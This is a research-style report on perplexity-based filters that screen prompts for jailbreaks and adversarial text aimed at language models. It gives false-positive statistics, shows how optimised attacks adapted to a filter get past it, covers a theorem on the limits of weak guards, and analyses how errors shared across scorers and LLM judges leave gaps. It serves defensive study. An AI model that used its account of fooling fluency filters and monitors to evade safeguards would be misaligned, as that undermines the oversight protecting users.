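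NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, in the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes two checks that use GPT-2 Large to screen prompts. One compares a prompt's length with its perplexity, so long, predictable prompts score high. The other measures the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end.

### Agreement on ordinary text

The best evidence for small scorers comes from developers choosing training data. They have more text than they can use, so some of them rank it by perplexity under a small model and train a larger model on part of it.

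In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a scorer with 125 million parameters to discard half of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and trained a model 24 times larger, with 3 billion parameters, on the other half. This model averaged 20.7 across 33 benchmarks, compared with 18.6 for the same model trained without selection, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

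The half of the text with the highest perplexity worked best on one collection, but on Dolma, which is mostly web pages, the middle half did. A perplexity filter keeps the most predictable text, so these results support the small model's ranking but not the idea that lower perplexity is better.

Small and large models also rank individual texts in a similar order. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Superfiltering*, scored three collections of instructions and responses with several models and compared the results with those from Llama 2 7B. They then selected the most difficult examples by a related score, which divides the perplexity of a response given its instruction by its perplexity alone. The ranges cover the three collections:

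| Scorer | Parameters | Rank correlation with Llama 2 7B, by perplexity | Overlap with Llama 2 7B's top 5%, by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.73–0.76 | 24–42% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 0.79–0.81 | 21–44% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.80–0.82 | 18–44% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.84–0.86 | 33–52% |

The smallest GPT-2 was about 20 times as fast as Llama 2 7B, and large models trained on the 5 percent of the data it selected did better than models trained on all of it. GPT-Neo agreed with Llama more closely than the slightly larger GPT-2 XL did, so agreement probably depends on training data as well as size.

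These correlations are lower than the 0.90 that Garcés Arias and colleagues found between GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction data is more uniform than their collection, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how well models' scores agree across ordinary prompts.

The overlap figures matter more for a filter than the overall correlation does, because a filter acts only on texts at the extreme end of a ranking. Two models can agree fairly well about a whole collection and still choose mostly different texts for the top 5 percent. Increasing GPT-2's size at least fivefold raised the overall correlation but did little to increase this overlap.

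Two models can also agree on average but disagree about individual passages, which matters because a filter has to judge individual prompts. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on ten sets of text. Changing the training text usually affected the average loss (the average negative log-probability) of a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter one in much the same way. For individual passages, the two sizes agreed closely on most of one test set but less well on another.

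How the small model was trained also affects how closely it agrees with the larger one. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), small models ranked training sets in roughly the same order as large ones, with a correlation below 0.75. When the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, the correlation rose above 0.92. GPT-2 was trained in 2019, so anyone who uses it as a filter has to accept whatever agreement that training produced.

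Some evidence favours larger scorers. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) selected training data with scorers of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best results. But the larger scorers had also seen far more text, and the researchers judged the trained models mainly by perplexity on held-out text. Ankner and colleagues found that this measure can mislead, since the data they selected worsened held-out perplexity but improved benchmark results. Both groups agree that the lowest-perplexity text isn't the best to train on.

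None of this shows whether a small model is good at screening prompts. Wrongly rejecting a user's prompt matters more than discarding a useful training document, because a developer has billions of other documents. More importantly, nobody had optimised the training documents to score well, so results on them don't show how a small model handles the rare texts on which scorers disagree.

### Legitimate text rejected

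Alon and Kamfonas tested their GPT-2 filter on about 175,000 ordinary prompts and 1,407 machine-made attack prompts. The best single threshold was a perplexity of 997. At that threshold, the filter would block Abad Rocamora and colleagues' misspelt version of "This film is good".

Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on two numbers, the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They graded each method by its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the first:

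| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, machine-made attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Reject above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Reject above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The scores allow a rough estimate of the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary prompts that the filter rejects. Nearly all the machine-made attacks were above 400, so an F2 of 87.0 percent implies that only about six in ten alarms were correct. The test set had some 26,000 ordinary prompts and 360 machine-made attacks, so the filter must have rejected about 1 percent of the ordinary prompts.

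Even a 1 percent false-positive rate is high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches every attack still raises about 100 false alarms for each one it catches.

Adding length as a feature helped because the attack strings were attached to complete requests, which made the prompts long, while many harmless prompts with very high perplexity were short. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, with almost no false alarms, judging by its F2 score. But it relies on attacks being long, which was a result of the search method used to make them. It also missed all 23 human-written attacks, which had perplexity as low as ordinary text.

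*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) reports higher false-positive rates. Each of the five models tested, most with about 7 billion parameters, scored its own incoming prompts, so the result isn't due to screening with a smaller model. The threshold was the highest perplexity in a list of plainly worded harmful requests. The paper also tests a windowed filter, which divides a prompt into blocks of ten tokens and rejects it if any block's perplexity is above the threshold.

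A windowed filter makes sense because ordinary text around a strange passage lowers the perplexity of the whole prompt. Suppose 20 tokens of gibberish have a perplexity of 20,000 and the text around them has a perplexity of 30. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 775 if there are 20 tokens of ordinary text, but only about 57 if there are 180. A window that covers just the gibberish would still have a perplexity of 20,000.

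But a long prompt has many blocks, and one unusual block is enough to reject it. These are the shares of ordinary instructions that each filter rejected:

| Model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues concluded that losing about one in ten legitimate requests would be untenable. They suggested that a system could instead send high-perplexity prompts for further checks.

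### Why code, other languages and short prompts suffer

The errors affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found that, among ordinary prompts, single words and short phrases had the highest perplexities, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, adds web addresses to the list.

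Short prompts tend to get higher perplexity scores because a model has little context for the first few words. Suppose each of the first two tokens has a negative log-probability of 8 and each later token has 3. A four-token prompt then has an average of 5.5 and a perplexity of 245, while a fifty-token prompt has an average of 3.2 and a perplexity of 24.5. A threshold of 100 would reject only the short prompt, even though its words are no more unusual.

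This problem is worse in conversations. A reply such as "the second one, in blue" is easy to predict after a question about shirts, but harder to predict when a filter scores it without the question. Scoring the whole conversation would help, but it would take more computation and increase dilution.

Code and non-English text get poor fluency scores mostly because of the scorer's training. GPT-2 learned mainly from English web pages, so it predicts Python or Turkish poorly even when the target model handles both well. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) compared GPT-2 with GPT-Neo on a different task, detecting machine-written text, and found that GPT-2 did worse, particularly on multilingual text. Its false-positive rate was about 6 percentage points higher. Tokenizers that split rare characters into predictable bytes can have the opposite effect, making text look more fluent.

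An overall false-positive rate can hide how unevenly the errors fall across users. If a filter wrongly rejects 1 percent of prompts, and all of those errors fall on the 5 percent of users who write in other languages, it rejects one in five of their prompts. Calibrating the filter on real user prompts, as Al-Lawati and colleagues did, makes the overall rate realistic but doesn't spread the errors more fairly.

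### Unnatural text let through

A filter can avoid most false positives by rejecting very little. Boreiko and colleagues (2025) scored text with a table of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of text, which is an even simpler model than GPT-2. They set the threshold so that 99.9 percent of real text would pass, then adapted several attack methods to produce text that also passes.

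With the filter, the strongest method's average success rate fell from 89 to 82 percent, and another method's fell from 28 to 24 percent. A filter that rejects only one real text in a thousand therefore stopped very little once the search took it into account.

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a common standard for comparing attacks more than a finished defence, and a table of word pairs suits that purpose. The same table applies to every target, whereas a filter based on each target's own perplexity would set a different limit for each model. A model could then seem more robust only because its filter was stricter. The table is also easy to inspect, because a researcher can trace a high score to particular pairs of tokens and look up how often they occur. Researchers can't trace a neural scorer's output this way, and its errors are harder to anticipate.

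The table's weakness is that it covers only neighbouring tokens, as did the 2-gram model that performed worst in Golan and colleagues' experiment.

A better scorer would reduce this problem, but a low false-positive rate limits how much it can help. The toy model from earlier in the report shows why. Suppose again that a search goes three standard deviations down in naturalness among texts with the same score, but now stops at the filter's threshold instead of at an average score. The table shows how far below average the text's naturalness can fall, in standard deviations of naturalness:

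| Ordinary text rejected | Scorers that correlate at 0.8 | Scorers that correlate at 0.9 | A perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

At the strictest false-positive limit, the better scorer makes little difference, and even a perfect one lets through text less natural than 99.8 percent of ordinary text. Most of this leeway for unnatural text comes from the lenient threshold that the limit requires. The figures assume a normal distribution, which is least reliable this far from the average. The trade-off doesn't depend on that assumption, because people write some very strange prompts, and any filter that accepts nearly all of them has to accept other strange text too.

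Jain and colleagues were more optimistic about filtering in 2023. They added a fluency term to the search and, at one weight, its prompts nearly always passed the filter that scored the whole prompt, while about 20 percent passed the windowed one. But those prompts worked no better than plain requests. The search couldn't make prompts both fluent and effective, though Jain and colleagues warned that better optimisers might. Results from Boreiko and colleagues suggest that this has happened, although their filter was also more lenient.

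Both studies adapted the search to the filter, which is essential for a fair test. The Google DeepMind report shows why, using a model's own defences. A set of prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0 worked 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. In new searches against Gemini 2.5, one method still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in one scenario. Similarly, a fluency filter that blocks gibberish from earlier attacks may do little against text selected to pass it.

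### Text that looks too fluent

Perplexity filters rely on optimised text being less predictable than real text, which is sometimes not the case. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested documents optimised to make question-answering systems give vague answers. A language model wrote the documents, and the researchers set no perplexity limit on the search because they expected the text to be fluent anyway.

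They used the area under the curve (AUC) to compare the perplexity of these documents with that of real passages on the same topics. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen optimised document has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Real passages | AUC |
|---|---|
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 0.760 |
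| General questions (Natural Questions) | 0.548 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 0.197 |

For the financial texts, the optimised document had the lower perplexity in about four out of five pairs, so a perplexity filter would reject mainly real documents. This probably has less to do with the search than with how language models write. Their text tends to be more predictable than human text unless they sample quite randomly, and real financial writing is full of figures, abbreviations and specialist terms, which makes it harder to predict.

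Reversing the rule would give an AUC of 0.803 on the financial texts, but only 0.240 on the HotpotQA ones. The operator would have to know in advance whether to reverse it for each subject.

A filter could reject text with very low perplexity as well as very high perplexity, which would catch simple repetition and some machine-written documents. But legitimate text often has very low perplexity. Legal boilerplate, standard forms and famous passages, such as the *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt that Mudireddy and colleagues scored, are highly predictable. More and more ordinary text is also partly machine-written, so a lower limit would reject writing by many people who had used a model to tidy their prose.

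The scorer in this experiment was Llama 2 7B, which was also one of the targets. Using a small scorer didn't cause the problem, and a filter that used the target's own probabilities would have had it too.

### A guard that understands less than its target

A perplexity filter measures how predictable the words in a text are, not what the text asks for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such a filter on 100 publicly shared prompts for getting past safety training, and the filter flagged none of them in 3,000 checks. This is less surprising given that the researchers had defined these prompts as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range. The 3,000 checks are also probably the same 100 prompts repeated for six models and five thresholds. Still, the result confirms that this method can't catch harmful requests written in normal English.

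Guards can also classify meaning directly. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *LiteLMGuard*, trained a small model to decide whether a phone's language model should answer a question. It took about 135 milliseconds per prompt and classified 97.75 percent of its test questions correctly. But the models it protected were small enough to run on a phone, and the gap in ability is much wider when a guard of that size protects one of the largest models.

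Any guard that is much less capable than its target will receive some text that the target can interpret and the guard can't. If the guard accepts such text, harmful requests can get through. If it rejects everything it can't interpret, it will also reject legitimate code, specialist notation and less common languages.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a theoretical version of this limit in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to open. A model that runs for long enough can open one, but a much faster filter can't.

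Informally, the theorem is that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. This applies to every test a fast program could run, including perplexity under a small scorer, whatever the threshold.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

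- The puzzles must be secure, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model and can't use the model's internal workings.
- The theorem guarantees only that some vulnerable model exists. The one in the proof is designed to open the puzzles and follow what it finds.

Ball and colleagues accept that this model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million through an Ethereum flaw in 2016. They conclude that external filters can't make a model safe. The theorem doesn't show this for existing models, since a filter that fails in the worst case could still stop most real attacks. But the theorem does rule out a general guarantee for filters that use less compute than the model.

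The obvious response is to make the filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need to be made safe and, once safe, could replace the original model. This overlooks some practical reasons for having two models. A guard only has to give a verdict, so its developers can train it more narrowly and give it no access to tools. However, a guard as capable as the model would no longer be cheap to run.

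One compromise is to use the small scorer to choose which prompts a more capable guard checks. If the scorer uses 1 percent as much compute as the guard and forwards 10 percent of prompts, the total is about 11 percent of the compute needed for the guard to check everything. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tests a similar arrangement for services where most traffic is harmless, with a statistical detector in front of the safety classifier LLaMA Guard. A false alarm then leads to an extra check instead of a rejected request. But the guard never checks the prompts that the first stage accepts, so fluent harmful text still gets through.

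### Scoring with the target itself

The target can also compute the perplexity of its own prompts, as the models did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. This removes the mismatch between scorer and reader. Both use the same tokenizer, and if the target was trained on plenty of Python or Turkish, it will give that kind of text ordinary scores.

Scoring prompts with the target model can also take little extra computation, because the model has to process every token of a prompt before it answers, and getting the probabilities adds little work. According to the Google DeepMind report, scoring with the model already in use may require no extra computation. But the target then has to process the whole prompt before the filter can reject it, so the filter saves only the computation needed to generate the answer. A small scorer can reject a prompt before the target processes any of it.

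The company that runs a model can get these probabilities, but outside researchers often can't, as Al-Lawati and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may therefore have to use a separate scorer.

The threshold also has to change with the model. Jain and colleagues set thresholds for five models by the same rule, but the models rejected between 2.7 and 11.1 percent of ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning can also greatly change the scores of unusual text, as it did for the random strings under Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model derived from it. A developer who filters with the target model and updates it every few months would need to recalibrate the filter each time, while a fixed GPT-2 filter can stay as it is.

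The most serious problem with filtering by the target's own probabilities is that many searches already use them to compute their fluency penalty, so the filter repeats a test that the search was designed to pass. As in the toy model, only a second scorer has a chance of detecting such text.

The target model can also fail to flag text that triggers the behaviour the filter is supposed to prevent. If it learned an odd phrase from a small part of its training data, it may give the phrase a low perplexity and also respond to it in an unusual way. A separate model that wasn't trained on that data would be more likely to give the phrase a high perplexity.

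How hard a scorer is to satisfy depends partly on whether the attacker has access to its probabilities. Anyone can download GPT-2 and optimise text against it, but the probabilities of a commercial model are often private. A company that keeps them private may get more protection from screening text with its own model than with a public scorer. If the company's model is open, the attacker can optimise text against both scores at once.

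## Can several scorers, or a model asked to judge readability, narrow the gap?

A second scorer can expose the first one's errors, as RoBERTa did with GPT-2's antelope sentence in Golan and colleagues' experiment. A search could therefore use the average of several scores as its fluency limit. Averaging helps only to the extent that the scorers make different errors.

### Several scorers in the toy model

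With one scorer, the search in the toy model lowered naturalness by 1.2 while the score stayed at average, because the scorer's error hid the fall. Now suppose the search holds the average of k scores at 0. If the errors are independent and each has a variance of 0.2, their average has a variance of v = 0.2/k. Among texts with an average score, naturalness then has this standard deviation:

√(0.8 × v / (0.8 + v))

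The standard deviation is 0.4 with one scorer, 0.298 with two and 0.248 with three. A search that goes three standard deviations down reaches −0.89 with two scorers and −0.74 with three. The fall is smaller with more scorers because texts that several scorers all overrate are rarer than texts that one scorer overrates.

Independent errors are the best case. Suppose half of each error's variance comes from a component all the scorers share, such as a gap in the web text they all learned from. Averaging doesn't reduce this component, so v is 0.1 + 0.1/k and never falls below 0.1, its value for two independent scorers. Adding more scorers therefore can't bring the hidden fall below 0.89.

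The last column of this table gives the average score from one more language model, which the search didn't use but which has the same shared error:

| Scorers averaged | Naturalness, independent errors | Naturalness, half the error shared | Score from one more model, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.60 |
| 2 | −0.89 | −1.07 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.74 | −1.01 | −0.25 |
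| 10 | −0.42 | −0.93 | −0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0 | −0.89 | 0 |

An extra model detects half of the fall in naturalness when the search uses one scorer, but less than a tenth of it when the search uses ten, although the text is still about one standard deviation below average in naturalness. Averaging the scores removes the errors specific to each scorer, so most of the remaining error is error that no other language model would reveal.

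A stronger search can also cancel the benefit of extra scorers. With three independent scorers, a search that goes five standard deviations down reaches −1.24, slightly worse than the original result with one scorer.

The rule for combining scores also matters. Suppose one scorer has memorised a strange passage and gives it a perplexity of 10, while another gives it 1,000. Averaging the log-perplexities gives the equivalent of a perplexity of 100, which might pass, but a limit on the worst score would reject the passage. This difference does not appear in the toy model, because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that a search does best with several moderate ones. A worst-score rule also rejects more legitimate text. If three filters each wrongly reject 1 percent of prompts, together they may wrongly reject up to 3 percent.

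Averaging a fluency penalty over several models has some practical support. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar (2024) saw a single-model penalty produce text that looked like nonsense to people, and judged this much less likely when they averaged the penalty over several models. This was an observation, not a controlled comparison, and they also added a repetition penalty, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the extra models.

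### Repetition

Repetition, which lowers a text's perplexity each time a phrase recurs, is the clearest example of an error that models share.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured this on 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles. They repeated the end of each passage and scored the result with GPT-2 Large:

| Change to the passage | Mean perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
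|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last token repeated 12 times | 34.9 | 0.4% |
| Last ten tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last ten tokens repeated 12 times | 4.84 | 0% |

A few passages with enormous perplexities inflate the mean of 412 but barely affect the last column. A single repeated token raised the perplexity of most passages. After 12 repeats, perplexity was almost always lower than the original's, although the text was plainly worse.

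Larger models have the same weakness. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested models from two families, with 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable under every model, even if it consisted of random words. In one example, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) had described the effect earlier, but found it weaker for improbable sentences. Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because the model in that study was smaller and learned from less text.

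Yan and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour repetition from ordinary writing. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again, as "otter" does in an article about otters. Models extend this pattern to sentences that no writer would repeat ten times. Any model trained on ordinary writing is likely to learn the same thing, and using a bigger scorer would not help, because Yan and colleagues found that the effect grew with model size.

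*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured perplexity with Llama-3.1-8B, which Al-Lawati and colleagues also used as their reference model. The perplexities didn't match separate ratings of coherence, apparently because highly repetitive output could score well. The paper treats its perplexity results as not particularly meaningful.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, still behave this way. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a model becomes more confident of a repetition as the repetition continues. Larger models got stuck less often. With little randomness in the choice of tokens, 76 percent of one 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to competition mathematics problems ended up in loops, compared with 37 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same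 family. But these figures measure how often a model starts a loop, whereas a scorer receives text that already contains one.

People respond to repeated text differently from language models. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages from spoken stories, one word at a time, and sometimes asked them to guess the next word. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row. For one passage, the correlation between people's accuracy and GPT-2's on the same words fell from 0.87 the first time to 0.24 the second and 0.05 the third. People improved gradually, while GPT-2 was almost perfect after one presentation. The likely reason, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), is that models can recall the exact words of earlier text and people can't.

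People may not find a repeated sentence natural even when they can predict it. Someone who has just read the same line nine times can guess the tenth, but would still wonder why the writer kept repeating it.

Thompson and Sklar added a separate repetition penalty because their search tended to repeat a token or short phrase many times. Adding more language models doesn't fix this, since they all give repetition good scores. The penalty increases with each additional occurrence of a token. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that this also penalises common words. About one word in twenty in English is "the", so a normal 100-word paragraph is penalised for using it five times, while a paragraph that avoided it would be penalised less but read worse. Thompson and Sklar suggest correcting for how common each token normally is.

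Researchers who only need to grade finished text can report repetition separately instead. *RangeSWA* lists perplexity beside the share of repeated four-word sequences and a measure of vocabulary variety. The paper strikes out any set of results whose variety falls below a fixed level and excludes it when picking the best.

Another option is to change the scorer. Vaidya and colleagues altered one layer of GPT-2 so that it relied more on recent words, and the mismatch between its accuracy and people's fell by 40 percent on words they had held back for testing. Such a scorer might reward repetition less, although the change also made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

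All of these remedies require knowing the error in advance. Language models may share other errors that nobody has identified, and a repetition penalty does not correct those.

### How far do the errors of different models coincide?

Researchers can estimate how much models' errors overlap by testing them on questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In the second, which covered 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different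 companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what accuracy would produce. It also treats two different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the paper compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this.

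The toy model needs a correlation between numerical errors, which one experiment by Kim and colleagues provides. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and they calculated each model's error by subtracting a human's rating from the model's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. This is probably too high for the toy model, because any quirk in the human's ratings affects every model's error and so raises the correlation.

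Studies of judging panels give lower figures. In these panels, several models vote on which of two answers is better, for example, or whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, their votes are worth this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports on a panel of nine models from seven families. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Human annotators did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three datasets.

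Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation among the judges was 0.21, and together they gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Among three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5), the correlation was 0.56. These three were right much more often than the small models, but they tended to make their remaining mistakes together.

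Putting these correlations into the toy model gives the following values for naturalness, compared with −1.20 for a single scorer:

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Two scorers | Three scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | −0.97 | −0.87 | −0.60 |
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | −1.03 | −0.96 | −0.80 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | −1.08 | −1.04 | −0.94 |
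| Résumé ratings (Kim and colleagues) | 0.65 | −1.11 | −1.08 | −1.00 |

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.39, using three scorers gives only about half the improvement it would if the errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.65, even an unlimited number of scorers would recover only a sixth of the fall.

These figures are rough, because wrong answers and misjudged fluency are different kinds of error. Two models could give different answers to a legal question and still overrate the same odd sentence. The correlations also come from ordinary questions, whereas a search looks for unusual text and may find text on which the models' errors coincide far more often.

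The choice of scorers probably matters more than their number. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model's errors and a small open model's. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Choosing models from different companies helped much less, since the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. A search that uses two scorers might therefore do better with GPT-2 and a large current model than with two large current models.

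A more independent panel can still be less accurate. On one of the two datasets, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the vote of the mixed panel of eleven.

Weaker judges can also outvote a correct one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. An average of fluency scores could fail in the same way if only one scorer gave a strange text a poor score. This is another argument for a worst-score rule, if the extra false positives are tolerable.

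### Asking a model whether the text is readable

A model asked to judge readability answers in words, so its verdict doesn't have to follow the average probability of the tokens. The model could rate a sentence unreadable even if every word in it was easy to predict.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, compared a filter based on perplexity under Llama 2 7B with one that asked GPT-4o to judge whether a text was readable and score it from 0 to 5. They set each filter's threshold to catch 80 percent of the optimised texts, then measured how many legitimate texts it wrongly rejected. They did this for texts from a search that optimised only for its main goal and low perplexity, and again for texts from a search that also optimised for a good readability verdict from Llama-3.1-8B.

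| Purpose of the optimised text | Low perplexity only: perplexity filter | Low perplexity only: GPT-4o | Readability too: perplexity filter | Readability too: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence a system that looks up documents | 13.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 63.3% |
| Get past a model's safety training | 99% | 5% | 99% | 25% |
| Get past a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Against text optimised only for low perplexity, GPT-4o did far better than the perplexity filter, rejecting at most 5 percent of legitimate texts while the filter rejected between 13 and 100 percent. Where the filter's false-positive rate was 99 percent, its threshold had to be below the perplexity of almost every legitimate prompt. Rejecting prompts below that threshold instead of above it would have caught a fifth of the optimised prompts and only 1 percent of the legitimate ones, so some optimised prompts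 were more predictable than almost all the legitimate ones. Length may explain part of the difference, since the legitimate prompts were everyday instructions, which are often short and so tend to have high perplexity.

GPT-4o's advantage shrank once the search took readability into account. Its false-positive rate rose to between 20 and 63 percent, even though the search used Llama's verdict, not GPT-4o's. On documents, GPT-4o then did much worse than the perplexity filter. The percentages for documents are all multiples of one thirtieth, so the samples were probably small.

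Text that suited Llama also suited GPT-4o, perhaps because it had become more readable, or perhaps because the two judges share errors. Only human ratings can distinguish these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues collected some.

They took 20 ordinary prompts and generated text for each at seven levels of Llama's readability score, which is based on how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". GPT-4o and three student volunteers then rated the texts from 0 to 5. The volunteers didn't see Llama's scores and were told to ignore whether a text was complete.

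| Llama's readability score | Mean rating from GPT-4o | Mean rating from people |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| −0.10 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| −0.05 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| 0.00 | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| 0.05 | 2.10 | 3.92 |
| 0.10 | 2.80 | 4.18 |
| 0.15 | 3.55 | 4.22 |

Both sets of ratings rise at every step, so Llama's judgement carried over to another model and to people. This evidence is stronger than what we have for most perplexity scores and suggests that much of the improvement in the optimised text was real.

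But the check was small, with twenty prompts and three raters, and means hide disagreements about individual texts. The optimisation was also mild, since it aimed for a set level of readability in a narrow range and apparently had no competing goal of the kind that causes the damage in the toy model. The raters didn't rate the texts from the filter experiment, where the search did have such a goal. They also judged only how easy each text was to read, not how natural it was.

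People's ratings also level off where GPT-4o's don't. Between scores of 0.05 and 0.15, the mean human rating rises by 0.3, while GPT-4o's rises by almost 1.5. GPT-4o's ratings were also lower at every level, so a filter that rejected anything GPT-4o rated below 2.5 would reject the average text at 0.05, which people gave a mean rating of 3.92. A threshold on a model's ratings should therefore be calibrated against people's ratings, even if the model ranks texts correctly.

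### Judges that prefer predictable text

A model asked to judge readability is still a language model, and its verdicts partly follow its own perplexity. For *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models, and asked eight models to make the same choices. GPT-4 had the strongest bias towards its own answers. It agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

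Wataoka and colleagues suspected that the judges were responding to familiarity, so they measured each answer's perplexity under the model that judged it. Of the six open models they could test this way, four (two versions of Vicuna, Koala and a model based on Pythia) favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. For these four, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. Dolly and StableLM didn't fit the pattern. In a further test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did. The explanation remains untested for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

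If this preference extends to judgements of readability, a search can raise a judge's rating by making text more predictable to that judge. The judge would then repeat some of the scorer's errors, particularly if the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues found a related bias when nine models marked answers to difficult questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

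Later work suggests that perplexity explains only part of what judges prefer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that all had low perplexity under the judge, which should have removed the self-preference bias if perplexity fully explained it. On a measure where 1 means no bias, the result was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for health questions.

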